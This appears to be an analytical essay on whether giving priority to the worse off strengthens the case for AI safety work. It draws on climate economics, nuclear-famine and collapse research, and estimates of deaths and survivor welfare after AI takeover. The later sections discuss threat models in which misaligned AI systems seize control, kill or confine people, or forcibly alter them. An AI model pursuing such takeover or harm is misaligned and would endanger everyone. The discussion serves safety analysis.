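The first row shows the objection from a richer future, where a prioritarian demands four times as much as a utilitarian before investing in people who are certain to be rich. A 5% chance of impoverishment is enough to reverse the order for ex post prioritarians, who now demand less than the utilitarian. It doesn't reverse the order for ex ante prioritarians, because they give little priority to a person with high expected well-being, and a person with a 95% chance of being rich has that. Adler and Treich find a similar pattern when a second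 generation's resources are uncertain. Ex ante prioritarians save less for it than utilitarians do, while ex post prioritarians save more than ex ante ones, and more than utilitarians if the priority is strong enough.

The reply therefore needs the ex post view. Adler and Treich list considerations on both sides. The ex ante view can prefer an option whose outcome is worse however the uncertainty turns out, which is hard to defend. The ex post view can reject a gamble that is in everyone's expected interest, which they call paternalistic. That complaint seems weaker for the distant future, because the good and bad futures would mostly contain different people, so hardly anyone has a 95% chance of wealth to offset a 5% chance of poverty.

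The bad future matters even more over longer periods. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the long-run rate depends on the worst-off people in the worst scenarios, together with the highest return the investment could have. Suppose the good future keeps getting four times richer every century, while people in the bad one stay at a quarter of our level. A utilitarian who was certain of growth would demand $1,024 in 500 years for each dollar invested today. With a 5% chance of the bad future, and the same payoff in both, the utilitarian would demand about $5.

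The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach would instead set the rate at the market rate of return, arguing that we could invest the money elsewhere and leave our descendants the proceeds. But an ordinary investment fund does best when the economy does well, and might be worthless in a collapse. Rendall similarly argues that commercial insurers probably couldn't cover everyone's losses after a worldwide disaster, and adds that we might spend the money before our descendants got it.

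Discount rates only value payoffs within a given future, which is a more serious limitation for AI. Fleurbaey and Zuber say that policies which change the probability of a catastrophe need other tools. Much AI safety work is of this kind. If it fails to prevent the catastrophe, the survivors may get nothing from it. The negative rate therefore applies most directly to things that would help survivors, and the value of prevention must be calculated separately.

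### Strong inequality aversion and early extinction

In *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues let policy change the probability of a catastrophe. They ranked 250 limits on total carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2250, from 400 billion tons (consistent with 1.5°C of warming) to 5,800 billion tons (more than 6°C). They varied the aversion to inequality between generations, which they call η, and the weight given to more people getting to live.

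When the risk of extinction didn't depend on temperature, they got the standard result. With η at 1.7 or more, the best policy allowed at least 3°C of warming, because the generations who would benefit from stricter limits were richer. They then assumed that each degree of warming above 1°C adds one in ten million to the yearly risk of extinction. With η at 2.5 and an intermediate preference for large populations, the best limit on emissions fell from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tons. As long as population size had some value, tight limits were now best both when η was close to 1 and when it was above 3. When each degree added one in a thousand to the yearly risk, the tightest limit was best for every combination of values they tried.

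Méjean and colleagues explain the result for high η by saying that strong inequality aversion makes a "small and relatively poor population" especially unattractive. That population is everyone who lives before an early extinction, and it is relatively poor because humanity dies out before growth can make later generations rich. The explanation therefore differs from the reply, which is about impoverished survivors, although the two sound similar. Méjean and colleagues do note that, in their formula, extinction is equivalent to everyone's consumption falling to a level at which life is barely worth living, so one could read the model as being about survivors at that level. Even then, it would not cover worse lives, for which priority makes the most difference.

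*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why raising η can shift the best policy in either direction. In a simplified case without ordinary climate damage, a higher η lowers the value of both extra consumption and an extra generation, so the best policy depends on which falls faster. Suppose a generation consumes ten times the level at which an extra life starts to add value, and gives up a tenth of its consumption. The sacrifice removes 2.5% of the value of that generation's existence at η = 1.5, and 0.24% at η = 3. If the generation is only 20% above that level, the same sacrifice removes more than half the value at either η.

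This gives someone strongly averse to inequality a reason to ask comfortable people to pay for preventing extinction. Its implications for prioritarians in particular are less clear, because η reflects both how much less extra money benefits people as they get richer and any extra priority for people with low well-being.

### From climate to AI

Greaves and MacAskill briefly apply this kind of reasoning to longtermism. They say that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case, since the work they recommend reduces catastrophic risks, and that a similar point applies, with minor modifications, to ex post prioritarianism.

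Someone who is averse to risk gives extra weight to outcomes with low total well-being, including extinction. But extinction leaves no badly off people in later generations for a prioritarian to give extra weight to. Whether priority to the worse off strengthens the case for preventing a catastrophe therefore depends on whether it would cause extinction or leave later generations badly off.

The priority function from the earlier worked comparison, f(w) = 1 − exp(−w/50), makes this more precise. Suppose the alternative to AI work is to help someone alive today whose well-being is +25. The table shows the value, per future life, of replacing each catastrophe with a future in which everyone has a well-being of 100. The unit is the value of a small benefit to the person at +25.

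| Catastrophe prevented | Utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 | 71 |
| Everyone at +25 | 75 | 39 |
| Everyone at +4 | 96 | 65 |
| Everyone at −25 | 125 | 125 |
| Everyone at −100 | 200 | 598 |

With priority to the worse off, preventing extinction keeps 71% of its utilitarian value, and preventing survival at +4 keeps 68%. Priority lowers the value of both because most of the improvement from +4 to 100 happens above +25, where each unit counts for less than it does for the person we could help today. The objection from a richer future overstates this reduction because it treats AI work as a small benefit to someone already at 100, which would count for only 22% as much as the same benefit to the person at +25. Priority makes AI work more valuable than it is on a utilitarian view only if the survivors would be below about −25. If the person we could help today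 is at +4 instead of +25, every prioritarian figure in the table falls by about a third.

Greaves and MacAskill are probably right that their case still holds under prioritarianism. A cut of a third, or even a half, hardly matters to someone who accepts their estimate that AI work does thousands of times as much good as the alternative. But the table doesn't support the stronger claim that giving priority to the worse off generally strengthens the case.

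A small proportion of terrible outcomes could change that. If every AI catastrophe led either to extinction or to survival at −100, only about 7% would need to end in survival for prevention to be as valuable on the prioritarian view as on the utilitarian one. If the survivors were at +4 instead, no proportion would be enough. The 7% figure depends heavily on the constant in the priority function, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't.

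#### How many people there would be

Greaves and MacAskill also point out that AI takeover and permanent authoritarian rule differ from extinction because there will be a large population whether or not they happen. Their case therefore depends less on the view that it is bad if happy people never exist. It holds even if we expect the future to be bad on balance, since we can still try to make it less bad.

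The reply depends, though, on who these people are. In a takeover as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, the AI system would have reason to "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings," and the large population that follows might consist almost entirely of AIs. The two argue that AIs could have moral status, in which case their suffering would count too. But someone worried about badly off *humans* can't assume that a takeover would leave many of them, and how many people would die in one is a separate question. The claim that there would be many badly off humans is more secure for authoritarian rule, where the ruler might want a very large number of human followers.

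#### What the forecasts measure

Climate economists can at least estimate how much a given amount of warming would reduce each region's consumption. Their estimates of catastrophe are much weaker. Méjean and colleagues had no data on how warming affects the risk of extinction, so they tried values from one in ten million to one in ten per degree each year, a range they describe as illustrative. According to Rendall, the economist William Nordhaus excluded truly catastrophic outcomes from a leading model by assumption. So AI forecasters aren't at much of a disadvantage in estimating the probability of disaster, but they have no way to estimate what standard of living the survivors of a given kind of AI failure would have.

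Expert surveys don't fill this gap. Greaves and MacAskill cite one, published in 2018, in which 352 leading AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence. They also cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which had the same median, though the attendees may have been unusually worried. Both surveys are too old to show what experts think now. More importantly, neither median gives a separate probability for people surviving in misery. The 5% could be all extinction or could include a substantial chance of survival at −100, and a prioritarian would value preventing these two risks very differently.

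The 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use in their own calculation covers only catastrophes at least as bad as human extinction. On the total utilitarian view they use there, a future full of people whose lives are hard but worth living is better than extinction, so the 0.1% excludes it. To account for such a future, the calculation would also need estimates of how likely it is and how long the poverty would last.

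## Survivors of a collapse caused by AI

Of the three kinds of degraded future, a collapse most resembles the climate disasters in Rendall's argument. Nobody rules the survivors or keeps them poor on purpose. Researchers have modeled parts of such a collapse in detail, although usually with nuclear war, a solar storm or a pandemic as the cause instead of AI.

### How AI could contribute

AI could help cause a collapse without any AI system taking power. It could make war between nuclear-armed states more likely, or help someone engineer a pandemic or disable power grids and communications.

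*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative hypothesis", in which smaller harms from AI build up over a long period and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one shock sets off a collapse from which society can't recover. Most writing on AI catastrophe instead assumes a decisive event, in which a superintelligent system abruptly kills or cripples humanity.

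Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Deepfakes and mass surveillance have eroded trust in the media and in government, automated trading has made markets unstable, and insecure household devices have given attackers a way into larger networks. None of these harms alone would threaten civilization, but then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

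Kasirzadeh's hypothesis explains how a collapse could start better than why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. The reply is that the modern world is much more connected, so a local breakdown can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a wider collapse. It may also be a reason to expect a slower recovery, since there would be no unaffected region to help. But it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the hypothesis and calls for simulations to test it.

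### How many people would eat

The best-studied case is famine after a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a projection that 0.26 to 5.3 billion people would lack enough food two years after the war. The range is wide because the result depends on the amount of soot, how food systems respond, and the method of calculation.

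Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modeled the top of that range. They assumed 4,400 detonations over cities and 150 million metric tons of soot, which would cool the world's cropland by an average of 16°C by the end of the second year. They then estimated how much of the population could get 2,100 calories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. With no food trade between countries and no adaptation, the answer was 15%. Adaptation and trade made a large difference:

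| Adaptation | No international food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Divert some animal feed and biofuel crops to people, waste less | 29% | 52% |
| Also ration stored food and feed people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also scale up resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods depend less on today's climate. Examples are seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Most of the team works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches such foods. They say their percentages are upper limits on survival, because the model leaves out the blasts, continued fighting, hoarding, migration and economic collapse.

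Those omissions matter a great deal here because most of the adaptations need working factories, banks and governments, which are what fail in a collapse. The same problem affects *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), which finds that the United States might be able to feed everyone without any farming. Doing so would take about 16% of the country's annual natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of new industrial plants. That is encouraging for a disaster that ruins harvests but leaves industry intact, but much less so for an attack on the grid.

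On the other hand, 150 million tons of soot may be too pessimistic even for a nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads for its large-scale scenario, less than half as many as Rivers and colleagues. It also finds that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when they would more likely fire about half. According to the review, uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonations to the effects on society, so no single estimate of the death toll should be given much weight.

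A cyberattack or a pandemic wouldn't darken the sky. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) compares a worldwide loss of infrastructure with a smaller nuclear winter that reduces wheat yields by a similar amount in the median country. In its model, most countries lose 25–50% of their food imports after the infrastructure failure and 50–100% in the nuclear winter, which hits the main exporters harder. The model cuts each country's exports in proportion to its harvest, but real governments would probably cut them further, since they have restricted food exports after much smaller shocks.

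### How the survivors would live

These models count calories and tons of grain. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* is one of the few detailed discussions of the survivors' lives. One of its cases is a disaster that kills half the world's population but leaves buildings, roads and the climate intact. Rodriguez doubts that food, water and power systems would then fail everywhere, but describes what would happen if they did. Several billion people would live for a while on food already in shops and warehouses. They would hoard and fight over it, and the leftovers would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. After that, several tens of millions would survive indefinitely by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming.

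That is only one or two of every hundred people who lived through the original disaster. A prioritarian cares about the deaths as well as the survivors' poverty. On the whole-life reading, a child who dies at ten is worse off than one who lives on in conditions of +4, so many of the worst off in a collapse would be children who starve, and an argument based only on survivors leaves them out.

Survivors living by hunting or basic farming would probably be worse off than today's poorest people, as the reply requires. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers now, but many of them have some access to vaccines, medicines, markets and food aid, all of which a collapse would cut off. Life expectancy at birth was typically around 30 to 35 years before industrialization and is now above 50 in even the poorest countries. The National Academies expect disease, malnutrition,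 mental illness and mass displacement after a nuclear war, and possibly restrictions on civil liberties, but say that research on the health effects is limited.

The evidence on violence is weaker still. Rivers and colleagues leave conflict out of their estimates, and Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies without estimating how many people it would kill. More deaths do not always leave survivors worse off, because survivors become destitute by losing the systems that produce and distribute what they need. In another essay, Rodriguez cites estimates that the Black Death killed 23–60% of Europe's population and left survivors with as much as double the resources they had before, since fewer people shared the same fields and tools. A pandemic that spared modern industry could conceivably do the same.

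It also isn't clear that the survivors' lives would fall below zero. Many people's lives would during the famine, at least for a time. But a settled farming life with high child mortality could still be worth living for most people. If so, the survivors would be closer to the earlier +4 than to −25, and priority to the worse off wouldn't make their future count as worse than extinction.

### Whether humanity would recover

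*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Societies could eventually recover even if it took centuries. A utilitarian who expects a very long future may see those centuries as a small delay, while a prioritarian would give more weight to the many badly off people who could live during them.

Rodriguez argues that a collapse is unlikely to end in extinction, because survivors would be scattered and face different problems. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. Shared threats such as a long nuclear winter would raise that chance, but Rodriguez still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even if the initial disaster kills 99.99% of people.

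Farming would probably return after a collapse, since it arose separately in several places once the climate became stable. Rebuilding industry is less certain, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Rodriguez guesses that if history ran again, getting from farming to industry would typically take about 10,000 years, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. Survivors would have books, tools, scrap and some remembered skills, which Rodriguez expects to make the process roughly 3 to 90 times faster. This gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000, with a 97–99.99% chance of recovery. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, is also optimistic about recovery, even after the loss of 99% of the population, but worries that we are burning the easily mined coal that survivors would need.

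The 97–99.99% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that humanity will recover if it survives long enough. It measures only the chance of avoiding natural extinction for as long as recovery takes, based on a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, published it more than two years later, and warned then that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. In particular, Rodriguez had come to think permanent stagnation more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

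Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that recovering once isn't enough. Any civilization with technology like ours goes through a dangerous period in which it could destroy itself. Each one also uses up the fuel and ores that are easiest to reach, so the next develops more slowly and spends longer in danger. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the dangerous period has N years left, then

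chance of getting through = (1 − r)^N

If the yearly risk is 0.3% and the dangerous period lasts 155 years, of which we have lived through 80, our chance of surviving the remaining 75 years is 80%. A successor would have to survive all 155 years, and with resources as good as ours, its chance would be 63%. If depleted resources made development 1.4 times slower, the chance would be 52%. It would be 16% if development were 4 times slower, and effectively zero if it were 16 times slower.

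For Arepo, getting through means spreading to other stars. The argument also matters to people who don't share that goal, because the same calculation gives the chance of avoiding another collapse for N years. Its weak point is the slowdown, which Arepo says is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, and the results depend almost entirely on it.

Survivors would also inherit a lot of metal that we have mined and refined. Arepo credits this objection to Rodriguez and Carl Shulman, and replies that much of the metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years. The metal would therefore help a quick recovery much more than a slow one, and Rodriguez's best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for recovery includes both. Fossil fuels support Arepo's argument better, because nobody can reuse burned coal. These points make slower recoveries and repeated collapses plausible, but they don't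 establish that people would stay poor forever.

### Two generations or permanent poverty

Suppose one collapse lasts two generations, about 60 years, before growth resumes, and another lasts until humanity goes extinct. At Rodriguez's rate of natural extinction, the permanent collapse would last 870,000 years on average. If everyone in both falls equally far short of a decent life, we can compare total deprivation by multiplying the number of people by years. The table also includes the longest recovery times in Rodriguez's best-guess and pessimistic ranges.

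| Length of the collapse | Person-years of deprivation, 80 million people | 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 5 billion | 48 billion |
| 3,700 years | 300 billion | 3 trillion |
| 33,000 years | 2.6 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 870,000 years | 70 trillion | 700 trillion |

For comparison, the 3 billion deprived lives assumed earlier for today's poverty come to 180 billion person-years, at 60 years each.

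With 800 million survivors, the two-generation collapse would contain about a quarter as much deprivation as today's poverty. If it has a 5% chance of happening, its expected deprivation is about 1% of today's, and even with 4 billion survivors the figure is only 7%. The survivors might fall further below a decent life than today's poor do, which would narrow the gap, but they would have to fall much further to close it. There is still a strong case for preventing such a collapse, because it could kill billions of people. That case doesn't depend much on the survivors being badly off, and a utilitarian would accept it too.

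By contrast, a permanent collapse with 800 million people living through it at any one time would produce as much expected deprivation as today's poverty if its chance were about 1 in 3,900. So the reply, as applied to collapse, depends mostly on the chance that poverty lasts for thousands of years or forever, for which the evidence is weakest. Nobody can say whether the chance of permanent poverty after a collapse is 10% or 0.01%, a difference that changes the total expected deprivation a thousandfold.

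The number of initial survivors matters less the longer a collapse lasts. In a 60-year collapse, ten times as many survivors means about ten times as much deprivation. Over longer periods, the population would grow until it reached the limit of the food supply. Growing at 0.5% a year, 80 million people would become 800 million in about 460 years. After that, the size of the population would depend mainly on whether people could farm, and hardly at all on how many had died at the start.

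Counting deprivation this way also has the odd result that a permanent collapse is worse when the land can feed more people. If those people's lives are worth living, the prioritarian sum without a critical level ranks the collapse with more people as better.

### What is specific to AI

Many of the best protections work whatever causes the collapse. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) covers foods for both the loss of sunlight and the loss of infrastructure. Food reserves help in either case, and disease surveillance and vaccines are useful whether or not someone used AI to design the pathogen. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapse and recovery, suggests preserving essential knowledge and seeds so that more survives and rebuilding is faster. The Svalbard seed vault already holds more than a million samples.

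AI mainly changes how likely a collapse is. Rivers and colleagues cite estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at roughly 1% a year. If AI raised that to 1.2%, making AI safer could remove at most the extra 0.2 percentage points, whereas food reserves would help in any nuclear winter. Arepo similarly argues that if advanced AI would "merely" collapse society, for example by triggering a nuclear launch, it may be better to work on preventing nuclear war or recovering from it. Someone who wants to help the survivors of a collapse therefore needs a further reason to work on AI.

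AI could cause several failures at once. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, it helps bring down the power grid, destabilizes markets and destroys the trust people need to organize a response. Plans that rely on factories and communications could then fail just when people need them, which is an argument for keeping some food and printed manuals close to where people live. Recovery might not remove the danger, because a society that rebuilt its industry and computing would eventually be able to build advanced AI again. Unless it had learned to do so safely, it could face another collapse from the same cause.

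## Life under misaligned AI systems

A collapse would make people poor by destroying the industry and trade they depend on. After a takeover, misaligned AI systems might instead expand industry enormously, but for purposes unrelated to people. Whether anyone survived, and how they lived, would then depend mostly on the systems' goals.

### How many people would live through a takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Both figures are conditional on a takeover happening.

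People could die for three reasons. AI systems that wanted the resources of space might first expand industry on Earth so fast that they boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere for energy and materials. They might kill people to make a takeover easier or to keep power afterwards, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Or they might actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

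| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Overall toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some motivation to prevent it. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motivation, and about a 20% chance that a slight one isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this a little because the motivation might be strong and some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that a large share of people die this way, which includes the 15% chance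 of extinction.

The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects all the causes together to kill around 35% of people. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of all people. In later comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt was slightly more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35%.

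If humanity survives a takeover, an average of 65% of people survive, which is more than five billion at today's population. But a death toll close to the average may be unlikely, because most takeovers could end near one extreme or the other. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and AI systems that had anything to fear from them would have a reason to kill them all. Systems with nothing to fear might take control with few deaths.

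Greenblatt also uses "death" more broadly than usual. If an AI system rewired people's brains so that they approved of it, Greenblatt would count them as dead. The same goes for people whom an AI system turned into uploads (digital copies of their minds) against their will, if they would still object after thinking it over. Some of the "dead" half would therefore be alive in the ordinary sense, and they might be among the worst off. Greenblatt adds that people could suffer fates as bad as death, or worse, without dying, but gives no probability for this.

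### Whether slight caring would keep people alive

The estimate depends heavily on whether AI systems would care about people at least slightly, meaning that they would give up something else to keep people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that completely indifferent systems would kill us because they could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people left alone might build a rival AI. He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remained after they stopped being useful are there because some people like them.

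Greenblatt agrees about indifferent systems, but thinks sparing people would take so few resources that a very weak preference for doing so could be enough. Sparing them would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Any delay would put some resources out of reach, because distant galaxies are gradually becoming unreachable as the universe expands. Greenblatt estimates this loss at well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce it to about a trillionth.

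Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued along the same lines in reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on goals as minor as treating fictional characters well. Christiano thought the chance that a takeover kills billions was closer to 50% than to 99%, and that conflict was a more likely cause than indifference. For example, AI systems fighting each other might take resources from people to win, and weak ones might need to kill people to stay in power.

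AI systems that cared slightly about people might still not act on that preference. If the systems were impatient, a month's delay could matter far more to them than the resulting loss of galaxies would suggest. If several of them were racing to expand, any that slowed down for people would fall behind. They might also never get around to helping, as human organizations rarely attend to very small priorities.

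An AI system that cares slightly about people might still spend nothing on them, according to one commenter on Greenblatt's notes, who compares it to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer one more galaxy to either. Greenblatt replies that not all caring works like this. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they care about what existing people want as well as about how the universe ends up. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are reasonably likely to pick up a weak preference of this kind without any special effort by their developers. Critics respond that Greenblatt is generalizing from a single example, humans.

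Much of Greenblatt's optimism rests on trade rather than on AI systems caring about people. In the comments, Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AI systems would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gives about a 75% chance that trade would provide sufficient reason, provided the AI systems are open to such deals and nobody offers more for something else. The other party might be aliens who want humans to survive, or a civilization that the AI systems could never contact but could cooperate with by predicting its choices, which is known as acausal trade.

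Many readers will find the argument from trade hard to believe. If rejecting it lowers the chance that the motivation is sufficient, given that it exists, from 85% to 35%, the chance that it both exists and is sufficient falls from about 70% to 28%. Someone who rejects the argument should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does, and many fewer survivors for a prioritarian to worry about.

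### What kind of life they might allow

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI system that cared about us slightly would rarely do so in a way that is good for us. It would have many preferences, and each would affect how it acted on the others. People who want to preserve nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI system that wanted to preserve humanity might still want to change us.

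Even an AI system with a preference for "free people getting what they want" could turn out badly. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't kill each other, then grant wishes that ruined many of their lives. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, letting the first person to master that world become its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and don't expect any of them to happen, because they think a takeover would probably leave nobody alive.

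The examples show that being kept alive is different from being treated well, but not how often the treatment would be bad, which nobody has a good way of estimating. The motive for sparing people probably matters a lot. An AI system that spared people out of respect for their wishes would have some reason to let them live as they liked, whereas one that kept them as specimens, or to sell to curious aliens, might not.

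Lasting material poverty seems an unlikely result of a takeover, at least if the AI systems expand into space. Keeping people alive would hinder the systems most at the start, when they would have to slow down or build shelters. After a few decades, Greenblatt points out, even giving humanity a whole star would use a negligible share of the available resources. Systems that were willing to keep people alive through the early period would need only a little more goodwill to make them comfortable. The first years could still be terrible, with billions dead and the survivors crowded into shelters. After that, the more likely causes of misery are confinement, forced alteration and deliberate harm. Greenblatt mentions that an AI system might hurt people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, and that this would probably be worse than death. But Greenblatt thinks AI systems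 are unlikely to set out to harm people at all.

Others expect people and AI systems to coexist, because very unequal parties often do. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. People protect bees, which pollinate their crops, and mostly ignore plankton. Bales similarly argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that nations often trade for what they could try to take by force, since war harms even the winner. An AI system might likewise prefer to trade if people could retaliate, or ally with some AI systems against others.

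These arrangements last only while the stronger party benefits from the weaker party, fears it, or has no use for the weaker party's property. Bales thinks AI systems would have reason to control people only within a certain range of ability, where they were strong enough to do so but could still gain from human labor or had reason to fear human resistance. Above that range, they would have little reason to dominate us or trade with us. People have mostly been indifferent to rainforest animals in the same way, yet have destroyed many of their habitats.

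Coexistence can also be awful for the weaker party. Billions of farm chickens exist because people find them useful, and many live in very poor conditions. So the argument from coexistence gives us reason to think survivors are more likely, but little reason to think they would live well.

### Losing control and living badly

Bales distinguishes three things that might happen to people. AI systems might have illegitimate power over people (domination). People might lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life (incapacitation). Humanity might lose its influence over where civilization goes (disenfranchisement), which is close to what "disempowerment" means here. Each can happen without the others. For example, AI systems might take over the rest of the galaxy and leave the Earth to us. People would then have no say in most of what civilization did, but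 could live as well as they do now.

For a prioritarian, incapacitation is the most important of these, because it most directly affects how well people's lives go. Yet many discussions of AI risk focus on control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper, so an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe could include outcomes in which a great many people live comfortably.

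| Outcome | How people might live |
|---|---|
| AI systems leave the Earth to people and take everything else | As well as today, or better |
| AI systems run the economy and people receive a generous income | In comfort, but dependent on a system they can't change |
| AI systems keep people in shelters or reserves | Safe and fed, but confined |
| AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy | Short of food and housing, perhaps like the poorest people today |
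| AI systems alter people against their will or deliberately harm them | Possibly at a level below neutral |

People could have equally little control in the last four of these outcomes. Being powerless might itself make their lives worse, particularly if they valued self-government or feared that the AI systems would change their minds. But powerlessness would have to make their lives far worse to outweigh good health, free time and plenty of money.

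### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also rely on human work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI did nearly all the work, this second kind of protection would disappear and the first would weaken. No AI system would have to rebel, and each could be doing exactly what its owner asked. (Greenblatt's estimates don't cover this, because they exclude power that AI systems get through honest trade with people.)

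#### The economy

Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose out to those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people still have plenty of money, perhaps from investments or government payments, but a shrinking share of the total. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Food and housing could become unaffordable while entertainment stayed almost free.

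If output grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from nearly all to 1%, their total income still rises about tenfold, so a tiny share doesn't necessarily make them poor. But if food becomes twenty times as expensive relative to other things, spending the same share of their income on food buys only half as much as before. A large rise in average income therefore doesn't guarantee that people can eat.

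The average also doesn't show what happens to people who have no investments and whose governments have no AI companies to tax. Many of today's poorest people are in that position, and they could be the first to go without necessities, even if most people in rich countries were comfortable.

#### Culture and the state

Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because groups that badly damage their own members tend to lose out to other groups. If AI systems created and spread most culture, an ideology could do people much more harm without dying out. In a milder outcome, human culture might flourish but become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better means of expression than ever but little influence on the countries around them.

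States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily neglect them. A government that got its money from AI companies and its security from automated police would hardly depend on its citizens. In a milder version of this scenario, public services work well and crime is low, but elections change very little. In a severe version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance to manage. To the people living under it, this could look much like AI-backed tyranny, although there might be no human ruler.

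Using one institution to fix another might only move the problem. For example, if governments replace lost wages with payments, people come to depend on the state for income just when it stops depending on them for taxes.

#### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse, but none that slows the process. In Jedlička's view, people losing their jobs and influence would notice and organize, as they have during earlier technological changes. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to push aside those who resist and automated police to make protest less effective.

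Jedlička is probably right that the change wouldn't be smooth, which makes permanent disempowerment less certain but doesn't clearly help the worst off. Jedlička expects that resistance could lead to serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives. People might win back some control, or a long conflict might leave them poorer than the gradual decline would have.

#### Why it might not be so bad

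Most people would lose little control to AI systems, because they already have almost no influence on the economy, national elections or which technologies companies develop. Yet most people say they are fairly happy. If AI systems replaced the bankers, officials and engineers who make these decisions now, daily life might not change much for everyone else, except that they would have more money and less work.

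Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost their power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite having been much richer at the start. Most of the landowners didn't become destitute, though, and many of their descendants are still well off. People might do similarly well if they owned even a tiny part of a vast AI economy. AI systems that traded with each other would have reason to keep property rights secure, and would gain very little by taking humans' small share.

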